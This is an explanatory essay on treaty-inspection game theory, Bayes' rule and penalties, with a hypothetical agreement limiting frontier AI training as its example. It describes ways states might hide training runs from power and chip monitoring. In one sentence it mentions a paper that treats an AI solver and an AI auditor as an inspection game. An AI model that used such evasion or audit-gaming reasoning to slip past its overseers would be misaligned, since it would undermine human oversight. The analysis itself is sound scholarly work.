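# The Probability of Cheating in Treaty Inspection: Equilibrium Values, Subjective Priors and Worst-Case Rules

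## The inspector's decision and the prior it seems to need

Treaties that limit weapons or dangerous technologies usually provide ways to check compliance, such as satellites, instruments, inventories and site visits. The evidence is often ambiguous, and an inspector has to weigh it. The inspector is the government or body that judges whether a state is complying and decides whether to respond. The standard method starts from the *violation probability*, which is the chance, before taking the new evidence into account, that the inspected state was cheating. Scholars disagree about where this number should come from. Bayesian statistics treats it as a degree of belief. Game theory derives it from both sides' incentives, because the inspected state chooses whether to cheat. Worst-case rules, also known as minimax rules, are an attempt to do without it.

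The running example is an agreement between two powers to limit frontier AI training, the process of producing the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips. No such agreement is in force, though researchers have drafted some. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of one, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor those above 10^22. Its drafters, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a milder bargain in which Washington and Beijing declare large runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Under either arrangement,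 the violation to worry about is a hidden large training run, and a party that sees signs of one must decide whether to respond.

### What the signs look like

Few factories can make the processors that frontier training needs, so an inspector can look for missing chips by comparing the number produced with the number that owners declare. The two numbers will normally differ. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and that the remainder includes many chips held by smaller known firms.

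Electricity use is harder to hide but just as easy to misread. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, about the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, draw some 26 kilowatts with their cooling. That is about as much as 20 American households use, and the load is steady day and night. Such flat loads are rare. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a comparable one. Utilities already search for hidden loads and have found cryptocurrency mines and cannabis farms. Parshall estimates that the farms stealing power in British Columbia in the early 2010s used 20 to 40 kilowatts each, about as much as a sixteen-chip cluster. An inspector looking for chips who followed up such a signal would have been right to suspect concealment, but would have found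 a cannabis farm.

Meters can also monitor a data centre that the state has declared but whose operator is suspected of training models while claiming only to serve them to users. Training alternates between computing and communicating about once a second, which gives its power draw a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, with an operator who made no attempt to hide the training, it caught at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But bulk query processing, a regular stream of user requests and the chips' power-management circuits can all produce a similar rhythm, and the 1% rate was measured on a simulated data centre with ordinary, irregular user traffic.

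Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, ranks whistleblowers first among the means of finding covert projects. As a model for rewarding them, the paper cites the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that rewards could tempt employees to make false allegations, and suggest paying only for claims that someone can confirm independently.

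Finding a physical site may not prove cheating either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that some methods of looking for buried data centres may not, on their own, distinguish them from other underground construction. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an evader who spreads thousands of chips over many small clusters, each below the reporting limit, and who denies doing anything forbidden if one is discovered.

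### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators faced the same difficulty in the early 1960s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions, but seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. The Western side therefore wanted the right to send teams to the sites of suspicious events, and the argument narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. In December 1962, Kennedy wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States had reduced its demand from 12–20 inspections to 8–10 and had hoped the Soviet Union would make an equivalent move from its figure of two or three. By the spring, the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviets would not go above three.

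Neither side presented its figure as the result of a measurement. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963), the American delegate described seven as a "forward move" towards the Soviet position and a token of interest in a treaty. Khrushchev wrote in his reply to Kennedy that he thought inspection unnecessary in general and had accepted a quota only to reach agreement.

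Seismology could help determine how many inspections a given degree of confidence required, but not what degree of confidence a government should want. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) put the number of shallow seismic events that Western stations could detect in the Soviet Union at about 125 a year. Seven inspections would have covered fewer than 6% of them and three would have covered 2.4%, although the share of the truly doubtful events would have been higher, since experts could identify some of the 125 as earthquakes from the records alone. At the March meeting the Romanian delegate quoted American politicians who had admitted to large errors in the earlier earthquake statistics, and argued that the Western demand was a political position presented as a scientific one. The objection was partly fair, because fewer earthquakes mean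 fewer doubtful events, and so fewer inspections for any given degree of confidence.

In the 1963 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a compromise on the number of inspections. He noted that 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, which had no important military installations. He argued that the United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and add two for the islands alone, with essentially the same deterrent effect as five anywhere. The proposal was not adopted. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty signed later that year did not need on-site inspections because it left out underground tests.

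Daley concludes that each number expressed a political judgment about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. Technical evidence limits the plausible range, but the choice within that range is political. A formal account of the inspector's decision should therefore separate the probability of a violation from how much an error in either direction would matter.

### From evidence to a probability

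The *prior* is the violation probability that the inspector starts with, and it is a *subjective prior* if it expresses the inspector's own degree of belief. An *alarm* is evidence strong enough for the inspector to treat it as a sign of violation. The *detection probability* is the chance of an alarm when the state violates, and the *false-alarm rate* is the chance of one when the state complies. The inspector can change how strong the evidence must be, but requiring stronger evidence usually lowers both rates.

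In the running example, the detection probability is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. An alarm is therefore 60/5 = 12 times as probable under violation as under compliance, and 12 is called its *likelihood ratio*. The absence of an alarm is also evidence. Its probability is 40% under violation and 95% under compliance, so its likelihood ratio is 40/95, or about 0.42.

These rates are illustrative, but an alarm this strong is plausible. The simulated results of Kimpson and colleagues would give a likelihood ratio of 96. But if one compliant data centre in twenty ran an innocent workload that always triggered the detector, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 6%, and the ratio would fall to about 16.

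Bayes' rule tells the inspector how to combine the prior with the evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *posterior* is the probability of violation after the inspector has taken the evidence into account. If the prior is 5%, an alarm raises the odds of violation from 1:19 to 12:19, which is a probability of 39%. In 2,000 such situations, the state violates in 100 and complies in 1,900. The violations set off 60 alarms and the compliant cases set off 95, so 60 of the 155 alarms are genuine. Most alarms are false because compliance is so much more common, even though an alarm is twelve times as likely when the state violates as when it complies. If there is no alarm,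 the probability of violation falls from 5% to 2.2%.

Several signs together can move the odds further. Their likelihood ratios multiply if the signs are independent both when the state is cheating and when it is not, so two such alarms would have a joint ratio of 144. But missing chips and unexplained power use are unlikely to be independent, because a company that quietly bought chips to run a commercial service would account for both. An inspector who multiplied the ratios would count this single innocent explanation as two separate coincidences.

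### From a probability to a response

An inspector with a posterior of 39% still has to decide what to do. According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector with ambiguous findings can request clarification, open a focused investigation, verify more intrusively than the agreement normally allows, demand that the other side switch off some or all of its computing clusters during inquiries, or impose a partial penalty. The running example reduces these options to a choice between responding and waiting. Its values are in arbitrary units, with zero for the case in which the state complies and the inspector waits.

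| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector waits | inspector 0, state 0 | inspector −11, state +2 |
| Inspector responds | inspector −1, state −1 | inspector −2, state −4 |

The inspector loses 1 if it responds when there was no violation, through money spent, lost goodwill and perhaps harm to the agreement's future. If the state cheats, the inspector loses 2 if it responds and 11 if it does not. The state loses 1 if it is wrongly accused and 4 if it is caught, and gains 2 if it cheats and the inspector does not respond. The calculation that follows does not use the state's values.

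Let q be the posterior probability of cheating. If the inspector responds, the loss is 2 with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is 1 + q. If the inspector waits, the loss is 11 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is 11q. The two are equal when q is one tenth. This is the *action threshold*, the posterior above which responding has the lower expected loss. In odds, the threshold is 1 to 9, where 1 is the loss from a needless response and 9 is the loss that a justified response avoids (11 − 2). The inspector in the example should therefore respond even when there is almost a nine in ten chance that the suspicion is unfounded.

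The political judgment of 1963 enters here. A government that put the loss from a missed violation at 101 instead of 11 would have a threshold of 1%. A government more worried about wrecking the agreement would assign a larger loss to a needless response, which would raise its threshold. The two governments could agree on every instrument reading and every probability and still act differently.

### Three ranges of prior

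The threshold determines which priors lead the inspector to respond. After an alarm, the inspector responds if twelve times the prior odds exceed 1 to 9, which requires prior odds above 1 to 108, or a prior above 1/109 (0.92%). After silence, the inspector responds only if 0.42 times the prior odds exceed 1 to 9, which requires prior odds above 19 to 72, or a prior above 19/91 (20.9%).

Below 0.92%, then, the inspector ignores alarms, because even after one a violation remains too improbable to justify a response. Between 0.92% and 20.9% it responds to alarms and to nothing else. Above 20.9% it responds whether or not there is an alarm, since silence from an instrument that misses 40% of violations cannot reassure it enough. One prior from each range illustrates the pattern:

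| Prior | Posterior after an alarm | Posterior after no alarm | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 0.2% | ignore alarms |
| 5% | 38.7% | 2.2% | respond to alarms only |
| 30% | 83.7% | 15.3% | respond in any case |

When the prior is outside the middle range, the evidence is useless to the inspector because no reading of the instrument would change what it does. Within that range, using the instrument lowers the expected loss. At a prior of 5%, responding only to alarms has an expected loss of 0.33, against 0.55 for never responding and 1.05 for always responding.

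The middle range is also wide, which helps an inspector who has no good way of fixing a prior. An analyst who puts the chance of cheating at 2% and one who puts it at 15% will recommend the same rule. Better instruments widen the range further. With a detection probability of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the inspector would respond only when there is an alarm for any prior between about 0.12% and 73%. Disagreements matter when the priors fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and such cases are easy to imagine with evidence of the quality in the running example. An official who thinks that a state with so much to lose would almost never risk a secret training run might have a prior of 0.5% and ignore the alarm, while one who thinks that any great power would try might have a prior of 30% and respond without waiting for an alarm.

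Seismologists can settle a dispute of this kind about earthquakes by counting them, because the rate at which they occur does not depend on who is listening. A state, by contrast, can learn a good deal about the inspector's instruments and guess at the inspector's costs. Parshall therefore argues that the target for detection should depend on how the evader sees the risks and rewards. The official who puts the probability of a violation at 0.5% ignores every alarm. A state that recognises this can cheat and collect its gain of 2 with nothing to fear, so 0.5% is no longer a good estimate of the probability that it will cheat. This leaves open what prior an inspector can hold about a state that decides whether to cheat by working out what the inspector will do.

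## How equilibrium sets the probability of cheating

The inspector's best rule depends on how often the state will cheat, and the state's best choice depends on the inspector's rule. Game theorists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. They call this kind of model an *inspection game*. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish such games from quality control, because nobody chooses strategically where defects occur in a factory's output.

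The field developed during the dispute over test-ban inspections. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a memorandum written for the American research institute RAND, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or tremors recorded under a test ban, and an opponent who may tamper with them to make detection less likely. The smallest interesting case has one inspection, two periods, and an opponent who will violate at most once and can see whether the inspector has come. If the inspector always came in the same period, the opponent could safely violate in the other. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the formulas for Dresher's game in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) give a probability of one third that the inspector comes in the first period. Coming early is riskier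 because an opponent who has not yet violated can then do so safely in the second period.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, connects this early work to the deadlock over whether to allow seven inspections or three. Under a quota, an inspector who uses a visit to check one suspicious tremor has fewer left to deter the next test. Avenhaus (2004) recalls in *Applications of Inspection Games* that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection in the same years. Between 1965 and 1968 the agency also paid for research by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns on players who must learn about the game from each other's actions. This research became a foundation of the theory of repeated games.

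Measurement error received less attention at first. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the shift to 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave inspectors the job of accounting for nuclear material. From then on, the models had to include statistics and allow for false alarms.

### A game about tickets

Avenhaus introduces the method with ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs 3, the fine for travelling without one is 60, and checking a passenger costs the transport company 1.50. The formulas are his, and the figures are illustrative. The company decides whether to check a passenger, and the passenger decides whether to buy a ticket. The model assumes that the passenger has no scruples about cheating.

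| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | company +1.50, passenger −3 | company +58.50, passenger −60 |
| Company does not check | company +3, passenger −3 | company 0, passenger 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable, because in every cell of the table one side would do better by switching. If the company checks everybody, everybody pays, and the company spends 1.50 per passenger without catching anyone. If it therefore stops checking, passengers stop paying. Once nobody pays, each check brings in 60 and costs 1.50, so the company starts checking again and passengers go back to buying tickets.

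In a stable outcome, both sides use *mixed strategies*, meaning that each chooses between its actions with set probabilities. A passenger is willing to either dodge or pay only if both cost the same on average. If the company checks a share p of passengers, dodging costs 60p on average and paying costs 3, so p must be 3/60, or 5%. The company is willing to check some passengers and not others only if a check brings in as much on average as it costs. If a share d of passengers dodge, a check brings in 60d on average and costs 1.50, so d must be 1.5/60, or 2.5%.

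At these rates a passenger pays 3 per journey on average, with or without a ticket, and the company takes in about 2.93. Each side acts at the rate that leaves the other indifferent, so the frequency of checks depends on the passenger's stakes (the fare and the fine), while the frequency of dodging depends on the company's (the cost of a check and the fine). If the fare doubled to 6, the company would have to check 10% of passengers, but 2.5% of passengers would still dodge.

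Ticket inspection in Munich allows a rough comparison with the equilibrium. In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint by the city treasurer that ticket inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. In equilibrium the fines would exactly cover the cost of the checks, however many there are. That condition failed, even though the actual frequency of checks was, according to Avenhaus, close to the formula's. With the figures above, inspectors who recovered half their cost would catch 1.25% of the passengers they checked, compared with 2.5% in equilibrium. Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers recognise the inspectors and avoid them, and that passengers differ too much in how often and when they travel to be described by one average. If the first explanation is right, the inspectors' records understate how many people were dodging.

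### Adding false alarms

A ticket inspector can tell a valid ticket from a missing one, but a treaty inspector often has ambiguous evidence. Avenhaus begins with a treaty game without false alarms. With the values of the running example, a cheating state gains 2 if it escapes and loses 4 if the inspector responds, so it prefers to comply whenever the detection probability is above one third. The inspector loses nothing by heeding the detector, because there are no alarms while the state complies and Avenhaus leaves out the expense of running it. Full compliance is then an equilibrium.

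False alarms rule out an equilibrium in which the state never cheats. If it never cheated, every alarm would be false, and the inspector would save 1 each time by ignoring it. But if the inspector ignored alarms, the state could gain 2 by cheating, and an inspector who expected this would start answering alarms again. A state that cheated would then lose 1.6 on average (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2), while one that complied would lose only 0.05 to false alarms. The state would therefore comply, and the inspector would again do better by ignoring alarms. As with the tickets, only mixed strategies can be stable.

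Avenhaus's inspector chooses whether to verify at all. The corresponding choice in the running example is whether to answer an alarm by responding or to ignore it. The inspector is willing to do either only if both have the same expected loss, which happens when the posterior after an alarm is exactly at the action threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule can then run backwards, from the posterior to the prior:

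violation odds × likelihood ratio = threshold odds

violation odds = threshold odds ÷ likelihood ratio = 1/9 ÷ 12 = 1/108

Odds of 1 to 108 correspond to a probability of 1/109, or 0.92%. This is the *equilibrium violation probability*, the rate of cheating that leaves the inspector indifferent between responding to an alarm and ignoring it. In Avenhaus's notation the odds are

e/(c − a) × α/(1 − β)

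where e is the inspector's loss from a false alarm, c its loss from an undetected violation, a its loss from a detected one, α the false-alarm rate and 1 − β the detection probability. The first fraction is the threshold odds, here 1/(11 − 2), and the second is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, here 0.05/0.6.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,900 cases, the state cheats in 100 and complies in 10,800. The violations set off 60 alarms and the compliant cases set off 540, so one alarm in ten is genuine. At that proportion, the inspector is indifferent between responding to an alarm and ignoring it.

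0.92% is also the prior below which a Bayesian inspector ignores alarms. That inspector's prior can be on either side of this threshold, but in the game the threshold is the only violation probability that can last, because each side reacts to the other.

The state must also be indifferent between complying and cheating, because otherwise it would always do one or the other. Let r be the share of alarms that the inspector answers. A compliant state sets off an alarm 5% of the time and loses 1 if the inspector answers it, so its expected payoff is −0.05r. A cheating state gains 2 unless the inspector answers an alarm, in which case it loses 4. This happens with probability 0.6r, so the cheating state's expected payoff is 2 − 6(0.6r) = 2 − 3.6r. The two payoffs are equal when r = 2/3.55, or 56%.

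So the inspector responds to 56% of alarms and never responds without one, since the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of violation from 0.92% to 0.39%. The inspector's expected loss is 0.10 per situation.

### Better detectors, same posterior

Now suppose the inspector gets a better detector, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection probability of 90%. An alarm is then 90 times as probable under violation as under compliance. An inspector who kept a prior of 5% would have a posterior of 83% after an alarm, up from 39% with the old detector.

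In equilibrium the posterior does not change. The odds of a violation are now 1/9 ÷ 90, or 1 to 810, so the state cheats 0.12% of the time. In 81,100 situations there are 100 violations, which set off 90 alarms, and 81,000 compliant cases, which set off 810. One alarm in ten is still genuine.

In equilibrium, exactly a tenth of alarms must be genuine. If the share were higher, the inspector would answer every alarm and the state would stop cheating. If it were lower, the inspector would ignore alarms and the state would cheat freely. A stronger detector makes each alarm better evidence of cheating but also makes cheating less common. These two effects cancel exactly, so the inspector is no surer that an alarm is genuine. The inspector's expected loss still falls from 0.10 to 0.014, because the state cheats much less often.

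The inspector also responds to a smaller share of its alarms, 37% instead of 56%, because the new detector catches more violations and fewer responses are enough to keep cheating unattractive. Wittman (1989) derives a similar paradox in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, where the inspector uses verification technology less often as it improves.

O'Neill directed his version of the argument at the Reagan administration. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that the government would seek provisions that "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". O'Neill replied with an example in which a better detector leaves the inspector less sure. The old detector signals guilt in 30% of violations and 20% of compliant cases, and the new one in 76% and 10%. With the new detector, the probability of cheating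 falls from 53% to 12%, but the probability of a violation after a guilty signal also falls, from 63% to 50%. That is the most ambiguous result possible, and it is also the threshold for action in his example, where a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad. The inspector is better off overall but more doubtful after a guilty signal, because it knows that the other side is unlikely to cheat against such a good detector.

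An official who judged a monitoring system by how convincing its alarms were would reject the better system here. It would be easy to make the same mistake with power monitoring or chip tracking under an AI agreement. Developers of these systems naturally report how strongly a positive result points to a violation at some assumed prior, but the prior would not stay at that value.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

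An inspector that responds to 56% of its alarms seems to have to choose at random which ones to answer, and governments do not openly make such decisions that way. This seems odd partly because the detector gives only two readings. Real evidence usually varies in strength, and the inspector can choose how much to demand before responding.

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, solve a game of this sort for nuclear plants. The operator may divert material, and the inspector compares the amount that should be there with the amount it measures. Measurement errors make the two differ even when the operator has taken nothing, so the inspector has to choose a threshold at which the difference triggers an alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir prove that the equilibrium is unique and that its probability of diversion is never 0 or 1. The odds of diversion follow the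 same formula as before, except that the likelihood ratio is now that of a difference exactly at the alarm threshold.

This means that the constant posterior applies only to a reading at the alarm threshold. Suppose that the inspector in the running example has a single measurement with normally distributed errors, and that a violation raises the expected reading by two standard deviations. In equilibrium, the inspector responds to every reading more than 2.43 standard deviations above the level expected under compliance, and the state cheats 0.64% of the time. A reading at the threshold gives a posterior of 10%, but most alarms are above it, and the average probability of a violation across all alarms is 22%. The inspector is indifferent only at the threshold and strictly prefers to respond to stronger alarms. It doesn't need to randomize, because chance variation in the measurements makes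 its response unpredictable enough.

The state's choices also affect the detection probability. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection as a statistical test in which the party under suspicion can manipulate the data. In the nuclear game, the operator spreads a diversion over several accounting periods to make detection as unlikely as possible. If timing does not matter, the inspector's best reply is to ignore the intermediate balances and test the total. The 60% in the running example should therefore be the detection probability for a training run that the state has hidden as well as it can. Kimpson and colleagues' 96% comes from a simulated operator that hid nothing, so an equilibrium calculated from it would understate the probability of cheating.

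### Priors that defeat themselves

Suppose an inspector disregards all this, adopts a subjective prior and follows the rule with the lowest expected loss for that prior. If the state can predict the rule, it will choose its best reply.

| Inspector's prior | Inspector's rule | State's payoff if it complies | State's payoff if it cheats | Resulting rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | ignore alarms | 0 | +2 | 100% |
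| 0.92% | answer 56% of alarms | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.92% possible |
| 5% | answer every alarm | −0.05 | −1.6 | 0% |
| 30% | respond in any case | −1 | −4 | 0% |

If the inspector acts on the trusting official's prior of 0.5%, cheating is safe, so the state cheats. The state complies if the inspector acts on the suspicious official's prior of 30%, because cheating is then pointless. It also complies if the prior is 5%, because the inspector then answers every alarm. In each case, acting on the prior makes it false. If the state knows the inspector's rule, only a prior of 0.92% can be correct, and only if the inspector answers the right share of alarms.

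O'Neill calls the underlying error "myopic thinking", meaning ignoring that the other side will behave differently when one's own system or policy changes. An inspector could make this error even while applying Bayes' rule correctly, because a prior based on the state's past conduct or general character leaves out how the state will react to the way the inspector uses that prior.

The errors lead to very different losses. The inspector with a prior of 0.5% expects to lose 0.055 by ignoring alarms (0.5% of 11), but actually loses 11. The inspector with a prior of 5% expects to lose 0.33 but actually loses 0.05, from answering occasional false alarms when the state is compliant. This is less than the 0.10 the inspector loses in equilibrium. On these figures, it is much safer to be too suspicious than too trusting, at least if the suspicious inspector responds only to alarms, because responding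 regardless loses 1 every time.

The suspicious inspector would struggle to keep its advantage. If it found that all its past alarms had been false, it would have good reason to lower its estimate, and it would eventually start to leave alarms unanswered. The state could then cheat again. An inspector that could commit in advance to answering alarms would avoid this problem, but the 0.92% equilibrium applies to an inspector that cannot.

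### What each side's payoffs determine

The equilibrium probability of cheating, 0.92%, depends on the inspector's losses and the detector's two error rates. The state's gains and losses determine only how often the inspector responds to alarms.

Changing the state's payoffs illustrates this counterintuitive result. If the state's gain from successful cheating rises from 2 to 3, the inspector has to answer 72% of alarms instead of 56%, but the violation probability stays at 0.92%. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, supposes that a state finds a false accusation worse than a justified one, because a violator keeps some of the benefit of its violation. If the state in the running example loses 5 from a false accusation instead of 1, the share of alarms answered rises from 56% to 60%, and the violation probability is again unchanged.

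Changing the inspector's payoffs has the opposite effect. If the inspector loses 101 instead of 11 from an unanswered violation, its action threshold falls to 1%. The violation odds fall to 1 to 1,188, a probability of 0.08%, while the inspector still answers 56% of alarms. The state must cheat this rarely because even slightly more frequent violations would prompt the inspector to answer every alarm. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the same principle to two AI models, a solver and an auditor. In equilibrium, the probability that the solver behaves as intended depends only on the auditor's payoffs. One corollary, that heavier penalties reduce inspection and not cheating, has been controversial enough for experimenters to test it.

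The state's payoffs also explain why the probability that a violation draws a response is nearly the same in all three cases. It is 34% under the original detector (0.6 × 0.56), 33% under the better one and 33% with the graded measurement. The state gains 2 if it escapes a response and loses 4 if it doesn't, so it breaks even when the inspector responds to a third of its violations. The exact figure is slightly higher because a complying state also loses a little from false alarms. The inspector therefore needs to respond to only about a third of violations, however good its evidence is.

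The state's motives still matter if its gain from successful cheating is above about 5.9, because it would then cheat even if the inspector responded to every alarm. The inspector would have to respond sometimes when there had been no alarm, and it is willing to do that only if the probability of a violation given no alarm reaches 10%. This requires an overall violation probability of 20.9%, the upper boundary of the range in which a Bayesian inspector responds only to alarms. The equilibrium violation probability therefore jumps from 0.92% to 20.9% as the state's gain passes 5.9. An analyst does not need to know the gain exactly, but does need to know whether responding to every alarm would deter the state. It might not deter one that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret training run.

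O'Neill's inspector was in this position with the old detector, which is why 53% of the states in his example cheated. His second example shows that beyond the limit a better detector can increase cheating. The old detector signals guilt in 44% of violations and 20% of compliant cases, and the new one in 46% and 10%, yet cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3% (odds of 1:7 and 1:6). The inspector here accuses after every guilty signal and occasionally after an innocent one, so the cheating rate depends on how reassuring the innocent signal is. Its likelihood ratio falls from 0.7 (0.56/0.80) to 0.6 (0.54/0.90), which makes it more reassuring, so the state must cheat more often before the inspector will accuse despite it. Both sides still prefer the new detector because it halves the false alarms.

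### What the equilibrium assumes

The derivation assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. The state must know the inspector's losses to cheat at the rate that leaves the inspector indifferent, and the inspector must know the state's gains to respond to the right share of alarms. Governments seldom know this much about each other. O'Neill relaxes the assumption a little by leaving the inspector uncertain about how much the state would gain from cheating. In his model no state randomises. States that would gain more than a certain amount cheat and the others comply, so the probability of a violation is the probability the inspector assigns to the state's gain exceeding that amount.

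Both sides must also know the detector's error rates. If the state in the running example believed that the detection probability was 30% instead of 60%, it would expect to gain 0.2 by cheating even against an inspector who answered every alarm (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4), and it would cheat regardless of how good the detector actually was. Either side could well make errors this large about methods that nobody has yet used against a determined evader, such as those proposed for AI agreements.

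The inspector also cannot commit to a rule. Weissenberger lets it commit and shows that a suitable rule can then induce full compliance. He notes that this result is not a Nash equilibrium, because an inspector who had secured compliance would be tempted to stop challenging anything. In the running example, only one party can cheat, and it decides only once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead models an AI agreement in which two governments each choose whether to pause or advance, so a government deciding whether to cheat must also consider whether its rival is cheating.

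Practitioners have objected most to the assumption that a state calculates whether to cheat. Avenhaus reports that arms-control officials and political scientists frequently criticise analysts for supposing that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. He replies that nobody can show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what the state would gain by cheating. This is a fair defence of considering violations, but it gives no reason to think that states really choose the way the model assumes.

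A weakness of the equilibrium is that the state, being indifferent, has no reason of its own to cheat 0.92% of the time rather than at some other rate. If it cheated 3% of the time, its expected payoff would be the same until the inspector noticed and began to answer every alarm. The inspector would find this hard to notice, because the higher rate raises the frequency of alarms only from 5.5% to 6.7%. An inspector who made one such judgment a year would see an alarm every 15 years instead of every 18.

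## Penalties, incentives and experiments on the equilibrium prediction

If real states behave as the equilibrium predicts, harsher penalties should not reduce cheating. Suppose the parties in the running example double the sanctions for a hidden training run, so that a state loses 8 instead of 4 when the inspector responds to a violation. The inspector then needs to respond to only 34% of alarms, down from 56%, to leave the state indifferent between cheating and complying. But the violation probability stays at 0.92%, because it depends on the inspector's losses and the detector, which have not changed.

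The standard economic account of crime contradicts this. In Gary Becker's 1968 model, people commit a crime when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a heavier penalty means less crime. Rauhut and Junker (2009) point out in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* that Becker left out the strategic side of enforcement, in which police and prosecutors also respond to incentives and their decisions determine the chance of being caught.

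### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasts two decisions. Someone without an umbrella who stays at home because it will probably rain can rely on the probability of rain, since the weather does not depend on who goes out. A driver in a hurry who wonders whether the police are patrolling faces a rational opponent. Tsebelis argues that it is a mistake to treat the second decision like the first, and calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who faced only nature.

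Suppose the fine for speeding doubles. Drivers slow down at first, the police then cut patrols that are no longer worth the cost, and speeding returns to its old rate. Tsebelis finds the fallacy of ignoring this kind of response in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis 1990) uses this argument against both usual remedies for crime, better social conditions and heavier penalties.

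Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Rauhut and Junker cite a large review of sentencing research that found no consistent effect of severity on crime, but also individual studies that found an effect. A null result would fit Tsebelis's argument, but it could also occur because criminals don't know the penalties. A fall in enforcement after penalties rise would be better evidence for his explanation.

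### Who collects the fine

In the Munich ticket game, contrary to the prediction, a heavier penalty reduces offending. Doubling the fine from 60 to 120 cuts the share of passengers checked from 5% to 2.5% and the share who dodge the fare from 2.5% to 1.25%. The transport company keeps the fines, so a higher fine earns it more from each dodger it catches, and checks are worthwhile even when fewer passengers dodge. Tsebelis's result requires a penalty that hurts the offender without changing what the inspector gains from a catch.

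The model in Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), *Inspection and crime prevention*, has the same feature. Their inspector pays c to inspect, catches a violator with probability λ and earns the fine f, while an undetected violation transfers l from the inspector to the violator. The equilibrium probability of violation is c/(λ(l + f)), which falls as the fine rises. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. Its example is tax evasion, where the tax authority collects the fines, as the transport company does.

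In an arms agreement the dependence is probably reversed, because sanctions usually hurt the government that imposes them. Suppose the doubled penalty also adds 2 to the inspector's loss whenever it responds, making the loss 3 for a needless response and 4 for a justified one. The inspector's action threshold rises from 10% to 30%, and the equilibrium violation probability rises from 0.92% to 3.4%. Cheating becomes nearly four times as common because the inspector wants to be surer of a violation before imposing the harsher penalty. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) derives a similar effect in a general model of law enforcement, where higher fines can make punishers less willing to punish if the law is uncertain.

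### Would repetition change the result?

In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Ordeshook objected that a proper model of crime needs more than two players and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Bianco objected that police and public interact repeatedly, so the model should be a repeated game.

If the game is repeated, the two sides can strike a bargain in which one does not offend and the other does not inspect. One avoids punishment, the other saves the cost of inspecting, and the prospect of losing these gains can keep both to the bargain. A heavier penalty then does reduce crime, because it lets the bargain survive under less favourable conditions. Rauhut and Junker agree with Tsebelis that such bargains are unrealistic outside small towns with few police officers and inhabitants. But two great powers bound by a treaty are more like the small town than the city, because the same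 parties deal with each other indefinitely.

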